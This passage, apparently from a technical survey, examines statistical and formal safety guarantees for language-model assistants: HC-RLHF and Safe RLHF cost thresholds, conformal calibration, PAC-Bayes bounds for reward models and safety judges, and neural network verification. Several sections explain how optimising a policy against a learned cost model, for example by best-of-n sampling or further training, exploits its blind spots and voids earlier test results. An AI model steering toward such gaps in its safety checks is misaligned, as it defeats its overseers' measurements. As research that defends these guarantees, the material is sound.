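| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

We would expect this pattern if the pessimistic constraint works. But each entry comes from one trial, and one success puts an upper bound of only 95% on the failure rate. Chittepu and colleagues also note that a single trial cannot establish a failure rate.

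### Where the theorem stops short of the claim

The guarantee concerns learned cost, so it doesn't cover harm that C fails to recognise. Averaging can also hide harm that C does recognise. If C assigns a cost of −2 to 90% of responses and +10 to the other 10%, the average is −0.8 and the policy passes comfortably, although C rates a tenth of its responses as harmful. The company could avoid both problems by having people judge each response and counting failures, as in the zero-failure bound. That requires thousands of human judgements for each candidate, whereas C can score the responses at almost no expense.

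The assumption that users' prompts stay the same after release can also fail, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 0.1% of prompts are dangerous requests and the assistant complies with half of them, so the overall rate of harm is 0.05%. If word spreads that the assistant complies, and dangerous requests rise to 2% of prompts, the rate rises to 1% without any change to the model.

The t-test's assumption of a nearly normal average is usually reasonable for thousands of cases, but rare large costs can break it. For example, a policy's responses might each cost −0.01, except for 1 in 5,000 that costs 100. The true average is about +0.01, so the policy is unsafe. But 4,000 test cases have a 45% chance of containing none of the high-cost responses. If they contain none, the scores are all identical, so the t-test adds no margin and the policy passes, even though δ = 0.1 was supposed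 to limit the chance of passing an unsafe policy to 10%.

Chittepu and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that does not assume normality. It requires a known range for the costs, and the margin grows with that range. For costs between −0.01 and 100, the margin is about 1.7, so the unsafe policy would fail the test even if no costly response appeared. For a more ordinary range of −10 to 10, the margin is 0.34, about four times the 0.08 that the t-test gave for a standard deviation of 4.

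### A threshold without a fixed zero

HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, so subtracting 5 from every cost leaves the training loss unchanged. A policy with an average cost of 3 would then have an average of −2, and the same responses would pass at τ = 0. The theorem is true for either version of the cost model, but the data don't establish that a cost of 0 is the boundary between harmless and harmful.

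Safe RLHF does supply such a tie. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. For each pair, the loss then has three terms:

−log σ( C(y⁺) − C(y⁻) ) − log σ( s⁺ · C(y⁺) ) − log σ( s⁻ · C(y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The last two terms treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary, with a cost of 0. These terms penalize shifting the scale. For example, if a harmless response has a cost of −1, adding 5 to every cost raises its label term from 0.31 to 4.02. HC-RLHF drops these terms, so a developer who uses it has to anchor the threshold in some other way.

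Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that the labels may be too weak to keep safe responses below 0. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels, and 20 responses yield 190 comparisons. In their example, the comparisons push a response labelled safe above 0 because it is slightly worse than other safe ones. The objection depends on how often the loss counts each label. In the formula that Dai and colleagues print, each comparison adds two label terms, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. If the network can set each score freely and no safe response is ranked as more harmful than an unsafe one, minimizing that loss never gives a safe response a score above 0.

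Real networks are less flexible. Pandit and colleagues also report actual errors. A Safe RLHF cost model gave one answer a score of 0.70, on the unsafe side, even though the answer refused to help obtain government secrets and called the attempt dangerous and unethical. They attribute such errors to sensitivity to keywords. Their own cost model, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

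A learned cost model can correctly place safe responses below zero and unsafe ones above it, yet still get the average cost wrong. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that a limit on average cost depends on how large the costs are, while Bradley–Terry training mainly learns their order. Suppose nine responses in ten have a true cost of −1 and the tenth costs 20. The true average is 1.1, above a threshold of 0. A model that scores the tenth at 4 and the others at −1 ranks and classifies every response correctly, but its average is −0.5. Li and colleagues expect learned averages to be too low because true costs often have a long upper tail, which Bradley–Terry models tend to flatten. Their remedy trains the model to score unsafe responses above a positive margin rather than just above 0. They prove that this raises the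 learned costs of unsafe responses relative to ordinary training, though the raised costs may still not match the true ones.

### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled calibration cases instead of using a model score of zero. They assume only that the calibration cases and the future case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption.

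Suppose the company wants to block harmful responses and miss at most 1% of them. It collects 999 responses that people have labelled harmful, sorts them by their C scores, and blocks every response that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest. A new harmful response from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the other 999. The company misses it only if it scores below the tenth lowest of those 999, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000. Adding 5 to every score raises the threshold by 5, so the company blocks the same responses. If C's scale varies from prompt to prompt, the 1% limit still holds, but the company will block more harmless responses to achieve it.

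Conformal risk control extends the idea to other losses. The developer picks the least strict setting for which

( sum of the n calibration losses + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss and α the target. The added B stands for the future case, whose loss nobody knows yet. With 4,000 cases, losses of 0 or 1 and a target of 1 in 1,000, the rule accepts up to three failures. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence accepted none.

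The rule is more lenient because it limits only the average risk over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. Any one set may lead to a risk above the target, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far above. In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) measured how often a single set exceeds the target. On an image-labelling task with 1,000 calibration cases, conformal risk control did so in 43.76% of 10,000 random splits. A method based on Hoeffding's inequality never did, but it attached 3.57 labels to each image on average, compared with 2.93 for conformal risk control. Their own method, which considers the whole range of losses consistent with the calibration data, exceeded the target in 5.11% of splits, close to its 5% allowance, with an average of 3.04 labels. A company that calibrates once and then serves millions of users has only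 one calibration set, so a public safety claim needs a high-probability guarantee.

Standard conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increases any case's loss. This holds for missed harms but can fail when the loss is the share of an answer's remaining statements that are false, since deleting a true statement raises that share. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a weaker property is enough, namely that the chosen setting is stable when the data change slightly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) proves that when a developer uses n cases to choose among k settings, the risk can exceed the target by an amount of order √(log k / n). Ignoring constants, that is about 3.4 percentage points for 100 settings and 4,000 cases, which is far too much when the target is 1 in 1,000.

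### Calibrating the policy itself

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues apply conformal calibration to the choice of a policy in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). They start from a policy π₀ that is known to be safe enough and an optimised policy π that nobody has tested. They combine the two by capping how much more often the new policy may choose a response than the old one:

π_β(y | x) is proportional to the smaller of π(y | x) and β · π₀(y | x)

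Suppose a model can give three responses, and only the third is harmful. The safe policy gives them with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the optimised policy with 20%, 30% and 50%. With β = 2, each optimised probability is capped at twice the safe one, which leaves 20%, 18% and 2%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 50%, 45% and 5%. The combined policy therefore gives the harmful response 5% of the time, compared with 1% for the safe policy and 50% for the optimised one.

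To choose β, the method starts near the safe policy and loosens the cap step by step. At each step it estimates the new policy's risk from the safe policy's labelled responses, weighting each by how much more or less often the new policy would produce it, and adds a worst-case allowance for the future response. It stops before the estimate exceeds the target α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is then at most

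α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were replaced. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.069.

The guarantee covers the policy that the procedure selects. Estimating the risk of many policies and choosing the least conservative one that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happened to understate. This effect, the optimiser's curse, also weakened the test of 20 model versions. The guarantee still holds only on average and assumes a stable mix of prompts. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation over many rounds, so the experiments use approximations. In a synthetic sequence-design task with a 14-million-parameter language model, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals soon violated the constraint, while the method kept violations near the chosen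 level. The experiments do not include training a chat assistant against a learned cost model.

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal methods during direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method uses calibration comparisons to build a set of plausible reward differences for each prompt, then trains the policy against the least favourable differences in the set. If people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the set misses the true differences with probability at most α. Otherwise the bound becomes α(1 + Δ/γ), where Δ is the average distance between people's real choice probabilities and the model's, and γ is a setting smaller than α. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, an average distance of 0.05 doubles the bound to 0.20.

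Liu and colleagues also prove that the pessimism can introduce a bias that remains no matter how many unlabelled prompts the developer adds. In their main experiment, the method predicted 66.6% of comparisons correctly, against 66.5% for ordinary direct preference optimisation, and made the prediction sets 2.78% smaller. Because the sets contain only differences between responses, developers cannot use them to tell whether a response is harmful in absolute terms.

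### Why a test result expires

A test result applies only to responses from the policy that produced the test cases. Suppose C wrongly gives its lowest costs to a kind of harmful response that makes up 1 in 2,000 of the assistant's outputs. A test of 4,000 cases has a 13.5% chance of containing no such response, in which case the company would correctly report an error rate below 0.075%. If the company then adds best-of-1,000 sampling against C, the assistant will serve a harmful response 39% of the time.

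Training against C has the same effect. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each reward a calibrated interval and reduces the influence of responses with wide intervals. But *Range-GRPO* (2026) points out that this calibration does not explicitly correct for policy updates, which move responses away from the calibration data and can break exchangeability. Its own method reweights the calibration cases to resemble the current policy's responses.

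HC-RLHF avoids part of the problem by testing the policy after training. The result applies only to that policy, and further training or adding best-of-n sampling creates a new one. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a company keeps training unsafe candidates and tests each on fresh prompts at δ = 0.1, the chance that at least one of ten passes can reach 65%. Setting δ = 0.01 for each attempt keeps that chance below 10%. Reusing the same prompts after a failed test is worse, because the developer has begun to fit the candidate to them.

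Reweighting old cases cannot fully replace new ones. If the original policy produced some harmful response once in a million responses, 4,000 calibration cases have a 0.4% chance of including it. The optimised policy might produce it half the time, and no weighting can recover a case missing from the sample. To rule this out, the company needs either fresh human labels on the optimised policy's responses or a limit on the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often that policy can produce any given response than the original did.

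## Generalisation bounds that hold for any prior

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") limit a model's true error without the labelled cases that a held-out test must keep out of training. The limit is the model's error on its training data plus a penalty that grows with the influence those data had on the choice of model. A company with few labels could therefore train on all of them and still state a guarantee.

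### Choosing a model after seeing the data

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for a single function chosen without looking at the data. Training breaks that condition because it uses the data to choose the function. If a million models each rank pairs by coin flips and are all scored on the same 100 comparisons, there is a 90% chance that the best of them ranks at least 73 correctly. Adding the usual margin of 0.12 (for δ = 0.05) to that model's measured error of at most 0.27 would give an upper bound of at most 0.39, even though its true error is 0.5.

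The remedy is to divide the failure probability δ among the candidates, as the company did with its 20 model versions. With a million candidates, the margin becomes 0.29 and the bound becomes 0.56, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

The shares need not be equal. A developer can give candidate h the share δ · P(h), as long as the weights P(h) add up to at most 1 and were fixed before the data arrived. With n training cases, Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every candidate at once,

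true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Since the statement covers all the candidates together, it covers whichever one training picks, by whatever method. The weights P are the prior.

### The theorem and its proof

The PAC-Bayes theorem extends this argument to continuous weights and to random choices among models. Song and colleagues state it for reward models that score steps of mathematical reasoning, but it covers any loss between 0 and 1. For a cost model, the loss can be 1 for each wrongly ranked pair and 0 for each correct one. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent training cases,

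average true loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

Q is the posterior, which the developer may choose after training. "Under Q" means that someone draws a network from Q and uses it. The inequality holds for all posteriors simultaneously, as *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit for the general form of such bounds.

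KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the developer's distribution Q from the prior P. If both distributions are bell curves of width s, each centred on a set of weights, KL(Q‖P) equals the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2s². The term ln(n/δ) is small. It is 14.5 for 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, and lowering δ to one in a million adds only 10.8. Quadrupling the amount of data roughly halves the penalty.

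Companies deploy a single network rather than drawing one at random from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one network φ, the KL divergence becomes ln(1/P(φ)), as in the weighted bound above. This requires a prior over a discrete set of networks, because a continuous prior gives any single network zero probability, which makes the penalty infinite. Rounding the network weights to a finite set of values produces such a discrete set.

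The proof combines a change of measure with a concentration inequality. The "gap" is a network's true loss minus its training loss, and λ is any positive number.

1. Change of measure: for any posterior Q, λ times the average gap under Q is at most ln(average of e^(λ·gap) under P) + KL(Q‖P). This moves the problem from Q, which depends on the data, to P, which does not.
2. Concentration: for any one fixed network, the average of e^(λ·gap) over possible datasets is at most e^(λ²/8n). Because P was fixed before the data, the same limit holds after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, the average under P exceeds that limit by a factor of more than 1/δ with probability at most δ.

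Together these steps bound the average gap under Q by λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ. The best λ would give √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), but it depends on Q and therefore on the data, whereas the argument fixed λ beforehand. Removing that restriction adds the extra ln n in the theorem. Song and colleagues do not address this point in the proof they print, although the theorem is long established.

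### A prior that nobody has to believe

The proof does not assume that the true reward has any weight under P, or even that it belongs to the model class. The prior serves only to divide up the failure probability. A prior that gives the chosen network little weight loosens the bound but cannot make it false. Bayesian bounds like those that Bengio and colleagues prove, by contrast, require a prior that gives weight to the truth.

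The bound is invalid if the developer chooses the prior by looking at the data. A developer who put all the prior weight on the finished network would have a KL divergence of 0 and, with 100,000 comparisons, a penalty of 0.009. A network that had memorised every training pair would then receive an error bound below 1%. Trying several priors is legitimate if the bound accounts for the choice. Selecting the best of 1,000 priors adds about 10 bits to the KL term.

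Bits are a natural unit here because the most useful priors favour networks with short descriptions. The developer fixes a code in which a string of bits tells a program how to rebuild each network. If no string is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, so they form a valid prior. A network with a description of C bits has prior weight 2^(−C) and a KL divergence of C · ln 2. If the company collects 100,000 comparisons and sets δ = 0.05, the penalties are:

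| Description length C | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 69 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 bits | 693 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 bits | 6,931 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 693,147 | 1.86 |

To claim 90% accuracy for a 1,000-bit model, the company would need the model to rank about 96 of every 100 training pairs correctly, because the penalty accounts for 0.06 of the permitted 0.10 error. For a million-bit model, the bound is vacuous even if the model makes no training errors.

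The table also assumes independent comparisons. If the 100,000 pairs come from 10,000 prompts with ten pairs each, pairs from the same prompt are not independent. The company can still apply the theorem by averaging the loss within each prompt and setting n to 10,000, but the penalty for 1,000 bits then rises from 0.06 to 0.19.

### Why large networks give vacuous bounds

A network with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 128 billion bits to describe. With 100,000 comparisons, the penalty is 666. It is this large because the developer could have ended up with any of a huge number of networks. A class that large contains networks that fit any set of labels, including random ones, so a good fit to the training data proves little.

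Bounds that treat every network in the class alike have the same difficulty. The one in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) limits the largest gap between training loss and true loss over all the Bradley–Terry reward models in a class, so it has to allow for the worst of them. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead assumes that the true reward is smooth and that most preferences are clear. The shortfall in reward then shrinks with the number of comparisons N at the rate

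N^( −β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α)) )

where β measures smoothness, α the clarity of preferences and d the dimension of the input. Text inputs have a large d. For d = 1,000, β = 2 and α = 0.5, the exponent is about −0.001, so 100,000 comparisons reduce the rate term by only 1% from its value at N = 1. The theorem shows that deep reward models can learn, but it gives a company no usable error rate.

Song and colleagues do not compute their bound either. They note that the prior density is rarely known and replace the KL divergence with c · (non-zero weights) · ln(all weights). One of their reward models has 7.11 billion weights, of which 2.9% are close to zero. With c = 1 and a million training cases, this gives a penalty of about 280. They use sparsity only as a rough indicator of which reward models generalise better. Among the five they compared, the sparsest had the lowest test error and the least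 sparse had the highest.

### Compression and priors learned from other data

Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so the developer rarely has to describe more than the change to the weights. The decoding program can contain the pretrained model without adding to the length of the description, provided that the model's training did not use the comparisons in the bound.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this change smaller by adding the product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix and training only those. It is still far too large. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, found that LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on their largest dataset. A more extreme method, TinyLoRA, trains only a short list of numbers v₁, …, v_u for each weight matrix:

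change in weights = U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from factorising the original weights, and a fixed random seed generates P₁ to P_u. The decoder can reproduce all of these, so the description contains only the numbers v, which the developer rounds to a few levels.

A larger network does not necessarily need a longer description. *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses networks using self-generated training data instead of rounded weights. For language models trained on the same 2 billion tokens, its PAC-Bayes bounds improve as the models grow, as does their test loss. These bounds concern next-word prediction, and nobody has yet applied the method to reward models.

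The company can also reduce the penalty by choosing the prior using data that it leaves out of the bound. It could train freely on 50,000 of its 100,000 comparisons, centre the prior on the result, and then make a 100-bit adjustment using the other 50,000. Only the adjustment counts towards the description length, and only the second half of the data counts towards n, so the penalty is 0.03 however large the network is. If the company makes no adjustment, it is running a held-out test on the second half, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller margin of 0.005.

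### Bounds for training against a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a language model on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, published in July 2026, computes useful bounds for a model with 4 billion parameters trained in this way. Its compression method, Progressive RLVR, works in stages:

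1. A teacher with an ordinary LoRA update learns the task by reinforcement learning. The bound does not depend on how anyone found the final model, so the teacher's size costs nothing.
2. A student with a TinyLoRA update writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each successive token (a word or word fragment). The student has 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all.
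3. The developer rounds these numbers to five levels and compresses the list.

Language models answer at random, so the same prompt can earn different rewards. The proof deals with this by drawing the random noise in advance, independently of the model. Adding suitable noise to the model's score for each possible next token and taking the highest total is equivalent to ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the weighted form of Hoeffding's inequality applies. For m training prompts and n answers per prompt, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every compressed model at once,

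true average reward ≥ measured average reward − Δ · (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

Here Δ is the range of the reward, which is 1 for right-or-wrong answers. The 2 ln C allows for marking where the description ends. To save computation, the experiments measured the reward on 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts with 64 answers each. This adds √(ln(3/δ)/(2 × 4,096)), or 2.2 percentage points, and changes ln(2/δ) to ln(3/δ). With δ = 0.05, the formula gives these gaps:

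| Task | Training prompts | Description length (bits) | Gap between measured accuracy and bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These match the reported range of 6–11%. The bounds also exceed the accuracy of the untrained base model by 9–51%, which establishes that training taught the model something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. Ordinary LoRA updates to the same model gave vacuous bounds. Compression reduced performance, and the students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training a TinyLoRA update directly, without a teacher, lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

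A company that can obtain fresh test problems will usually get a smaller margin by using them. If nobody used the problems to choose the model, the description-length term disappears from the formula. A test on 4,096 fresh prompts with 64 answers each then has a margin of 2.4 points, compared with 6 to 11, and the test also applies to the uncompressed teacher.

The bounds also require the base model, Qwen3.5-4B, to be independent of the training prompts. Its developers released it in February 2026, when the public problem sets used in the experiments already existed. If some of those problems were in its pretraining data, the model could have memorised answers without lengthening the description of the update, and the theorem would not apply.

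The more basic limitation for the company is that the reward came from a symbolic mathematics program, a set of unit tests or a database, so measured reward and true reward were the same function. Nobody has such a checker for harmfulness. If the cost model C replaced the checker, the theorem would bound only the assistant's average learned cost on new prompts.

### Bounds for reward models themselves

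No published work appears to contain a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound computed for a reward model trained on comparisons. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, prove a theorem for one. Their model infers hidden weights for objectives such as honesty from each prompt, and hidden features from each response, and computes the score from both. For N training pairs the bound is

true ranking error ≤ training ranking error + √( (D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) )

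D is the sum, over all N pairs, of the KL divergence between the inferred distributions of the hidden quantities and fixed priors, so it grows with N. If each pair contributes 2 nats, the penalty stays near 1 however many pairs the developer collects.

This bound can never fall below 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip. Under the priors, the features of both responses come from the same distribution, so the model misranks a pair at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, a distribution k nats away from the prior can lower that error rate by at most √(k/2). The average training error is therefore at least 0.5 − √(D/(2N)), and the penalty is more than √(D/(2N)), so their sum always exceeds 0.5. Liu and colleagues report that their model ranks 92.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the theorem provides no evidence for that improvement.

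The closest computed bounds, published by Lamb and colleagues in November 2026, are for safety judges, which are language models that classify a response as safe or unsafe. A cost model trained only on safety labels, like the one Pandit and colleagues built, performs much the same task. Lamb and colleagues adapted five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four datasets. Their method, LoRA-GT, is a form of TinyLoRA that shares one short list of numbers among all the matrices in a layer. In a judge with 32 layers, storing one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so LoRA-GT uses a single scale for the whole network, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

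This reduction in description length can make a vacuous bound informative. If a judge misclassifies 10% of the 792 cases in the smallest dataset, the theorem that Lamb and colleagues use limits its true error to 59% with a 576-bit description and to 27% with an 80-bit one. Their theorem is sharper than Song and colleagues' version when errors are rare. On the largest dataset, BeaverTails, which has 300,567 cases, a 528-bit description would add only about 2 percentage points to a training error of 17%.

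The reported bounds for LoRA-GT on BeaverTails range from 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. Ordinary LoRA had a test error 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, but its bound was 100%. Across all judges, datasets and error measures, shorter descriptions were associated with tighter bounds, while the size of the underlying judge mattered less. Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the correct label. This bound matters to anyone who sets a threshold on that probability.

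They present the method as a way to avoid setting aside scarce labels, but the benefit is debatable even with 792 cases. Holding back 158 of them for a test would give a margin of about 10 points, so a judge with a 10% test error would have a bound of 20%. The PAC-Bayes bound of 27% is better only if losing those 158 training cases makes the judge considerably worse. As with RLVR, the bound also requires that the original judge was not trained on these cases. Llama Guard 3, one of the judges tested, was released after BeaverTails became public in 2023, so anyone relying on the result would need to check that this condition holds.

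The theorem also allows a similar calculation for comparisons, with misranked pairs in place of misclassified responses. One obstacle is that a safety judge can already do its task before it is adapted, whereas developers usually build a reward model by attaching a new scoring layer to a language model. A layer with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, so with 100,000 comparisons the penalty is 0.48 even if nothing else in the network changes. Rounding the weights to 2 bits lowers the penalty to 0.17 but loses some accuracy. Starting from an existing reward model would avoid the problem if its training data did not overlap with the new comparisons.

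Lamb and colleagues' guarantee holds for responses produced with the same generating model, system prompt, sampling method and mix of user prompts as the certification data. Training an assistant against the reward model changes the generating model, so PAC-Bayes bounds on the trained policy, such as Tang and colleagues', need a separate term for the reward model's error on the new responses.

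## Proving properties of the network on every input

Held-out tests and PAC-Bayes bounds limit only a model's average error rate, so the model can still err on rare inputs. The company's every-input claim, however, requires the cost model C to give a complying answer a cost above 0 for every rewording of every listed request. Neural network verification can establish claims of this kind. A verifier tries to find a counterexample among the specified inputs, an input whose output lacks the desired property, or to prove that none exists.

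Some input sets are small enough to check every input. If a listed request has eight replaceable words with four synonyms each, it has 5⁸ = 390,625 possible wordings, which C could score in under seven minutes at 1,000 per second. If all the costs are above 0, the company has a proof for that request paired with one fixed answer, however large C is. A request with 20 replaceable words has 95 trillion wordings, and checking them all would take about 3,000 years. Verifiers avoid this by enclosing the inputs in a continuous region and reasoning about the whole region at once.

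### Bounding the output with intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network from one layer to the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u:

lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

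W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The lower limit therefore uses the smallest possible input for each positive weight and the largest for each negative weight. Many networks then apply ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the verifier applies it to both limits.

Take a toy reward model with two inputs, a helpfulness feature x₁ between 0 and 1 and a harm feature x₂:

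score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₂)

The developer wants to prove that the score is at most −0.5 whenever x₂ is between 0.5 and 1.

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. ReLU(x₂) lies between 0.5 and 1, so −2 · ReLU(x₂) lies between −2 and −1.
3. The score therefore lies between −2 and −0.5.

These three lines prove the property for infinitely many inputs. The limit is also exact, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 give a score of −0.5.

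Interval bounds can also be far too loose. An example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁), with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.1. The first term lies between 0 and 1.1 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.1. But the input to each ReLU is never negative, so the expression equals x₂ and is at most 0.1. The interval bound is too high because it is computed as if x₁ could be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

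The looseness compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter limits with interval limits at some intermediate layers of small image classifiers. This moved the final lower limits by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The limits still held, but a limit that is off by hundreds is too loose to support a useful claim about a score.

### Linear bounds, branching and solvers

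A method called CROWN keeps track of shared inputs by bounding the output with linear functions of the original input. In the loose example it cancels x₁ and returns the exact limit of 0.1. It becomes approximate when a ReLU's input z may be negative or positive. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

Suppose x₁ now ranges from −1 to 1. The first ReLU is at most 0.52(x₁ + x₂ + 1), and the second is at least αx₁. With α = 0, the upper limit on the expression is 1.1, which is no better than the limit from intervals, but with α = 0.52 the x₁ terms cancel and the limit falls to 0.58. An extension, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α automatically.

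Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and the expression equals x₂. If x₁ is negative, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 0.1. The limit is 0.1 in both cases, so the split gives the exact answer. But in the worst case, each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, so 30 of them produce about a billion.

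Solver-based methods translate the network into logical constraints. For example, y = ReLU(z) becomes y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and either y = 0 or y = z. To prove a property, such as "the score never exceeds 0.1", the developer adds its opposite as another constraint and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy all the constraints. If no such values exist, the property holds. Solvers can use failed attempts to narrow the search. NeuralSAT, for instance, records combinations of ReLU states that proved impossible and skips every later case that contains them.

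Branch and bound and exact solvers are both complete, meaning that with enough time they settle any question about a ReLU network. Verification is NP-complete for these networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Interval and linear bounds alone are fast but incomplete. They enclose the possible outputs in a larger set (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). If that set lies wholly inside the unsafe region, the network violates the property, and if it lies wholly outside, the property holds. If the set is only partly inside the unsafe region, the verifier has to split the inputs further or stop without an answer.

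A proof may also apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks round at every step. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected the field's annual contest. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another's refutation of it could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output qualifies only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. A company that needs costs above 0 should therefore prove that they are above a small positive margin, large enough to cover the rounding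 error.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Among the competition's entries, Kaulen and colleagues list two vision transformers, which share the basic architecture of language models, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component so that verification tools could handle them. The transformers classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The 2026 competition used them again. A reward model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large.

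The largest network on the 2025 list is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in its easiest problems only one pixel may vary. A network's inclusion on the list also doesn't mean that any tool solved all of its problems. Difficulty depends on how much the input may vary and how many ReLUs this leaves undecided, as well as on the parameter count.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin bounded a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights occupy about 4 GB, and needed 27 GB on a single graphics processor. Dividing the stored weights between two processors cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds, and they obtained a complete proof for one problem on an image classifier from the contest. During branch and bound, however, the α values for individual neurons took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights does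 not remove the main bottleneck.

Developers can also train a network so that its interval bounds stay tight, as the makers of several contest entries did. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, took a different approach because they judge that existing verifiers work only on networks far smaller than any modern foundation model. In their system, a large model interprets images and instructions, but a separate network with two layers of 32 units chooses the robot's action, using distance or position readings and a short summary from the large model. The verifier looks for regions of readings and summaries in which the small network never picks a forbidden action, whatever the large model has misunderstood. The certificate is probabilistic and allows a small unsafe share within the certified regions. Outside those regions, a runtime check replaces unsafe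 actions. In simulation, the combined system committed no safety violations.

Someone could build a reward model in the same way, with a small final network that combines a helpfulness feature and a harm feature, as in the toy model above. The three-line proof for that model assumes that the harm feature x₂ is at least 0.5. A robot's distance sensor measures the quantity that matters for collisions, but the harm feature would come from another large network, and the proof does not establish that harmful text makes x₂ high.

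### Properties one could state for a reward model

Several useful properties do have precise statements:

| Property | Statement | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
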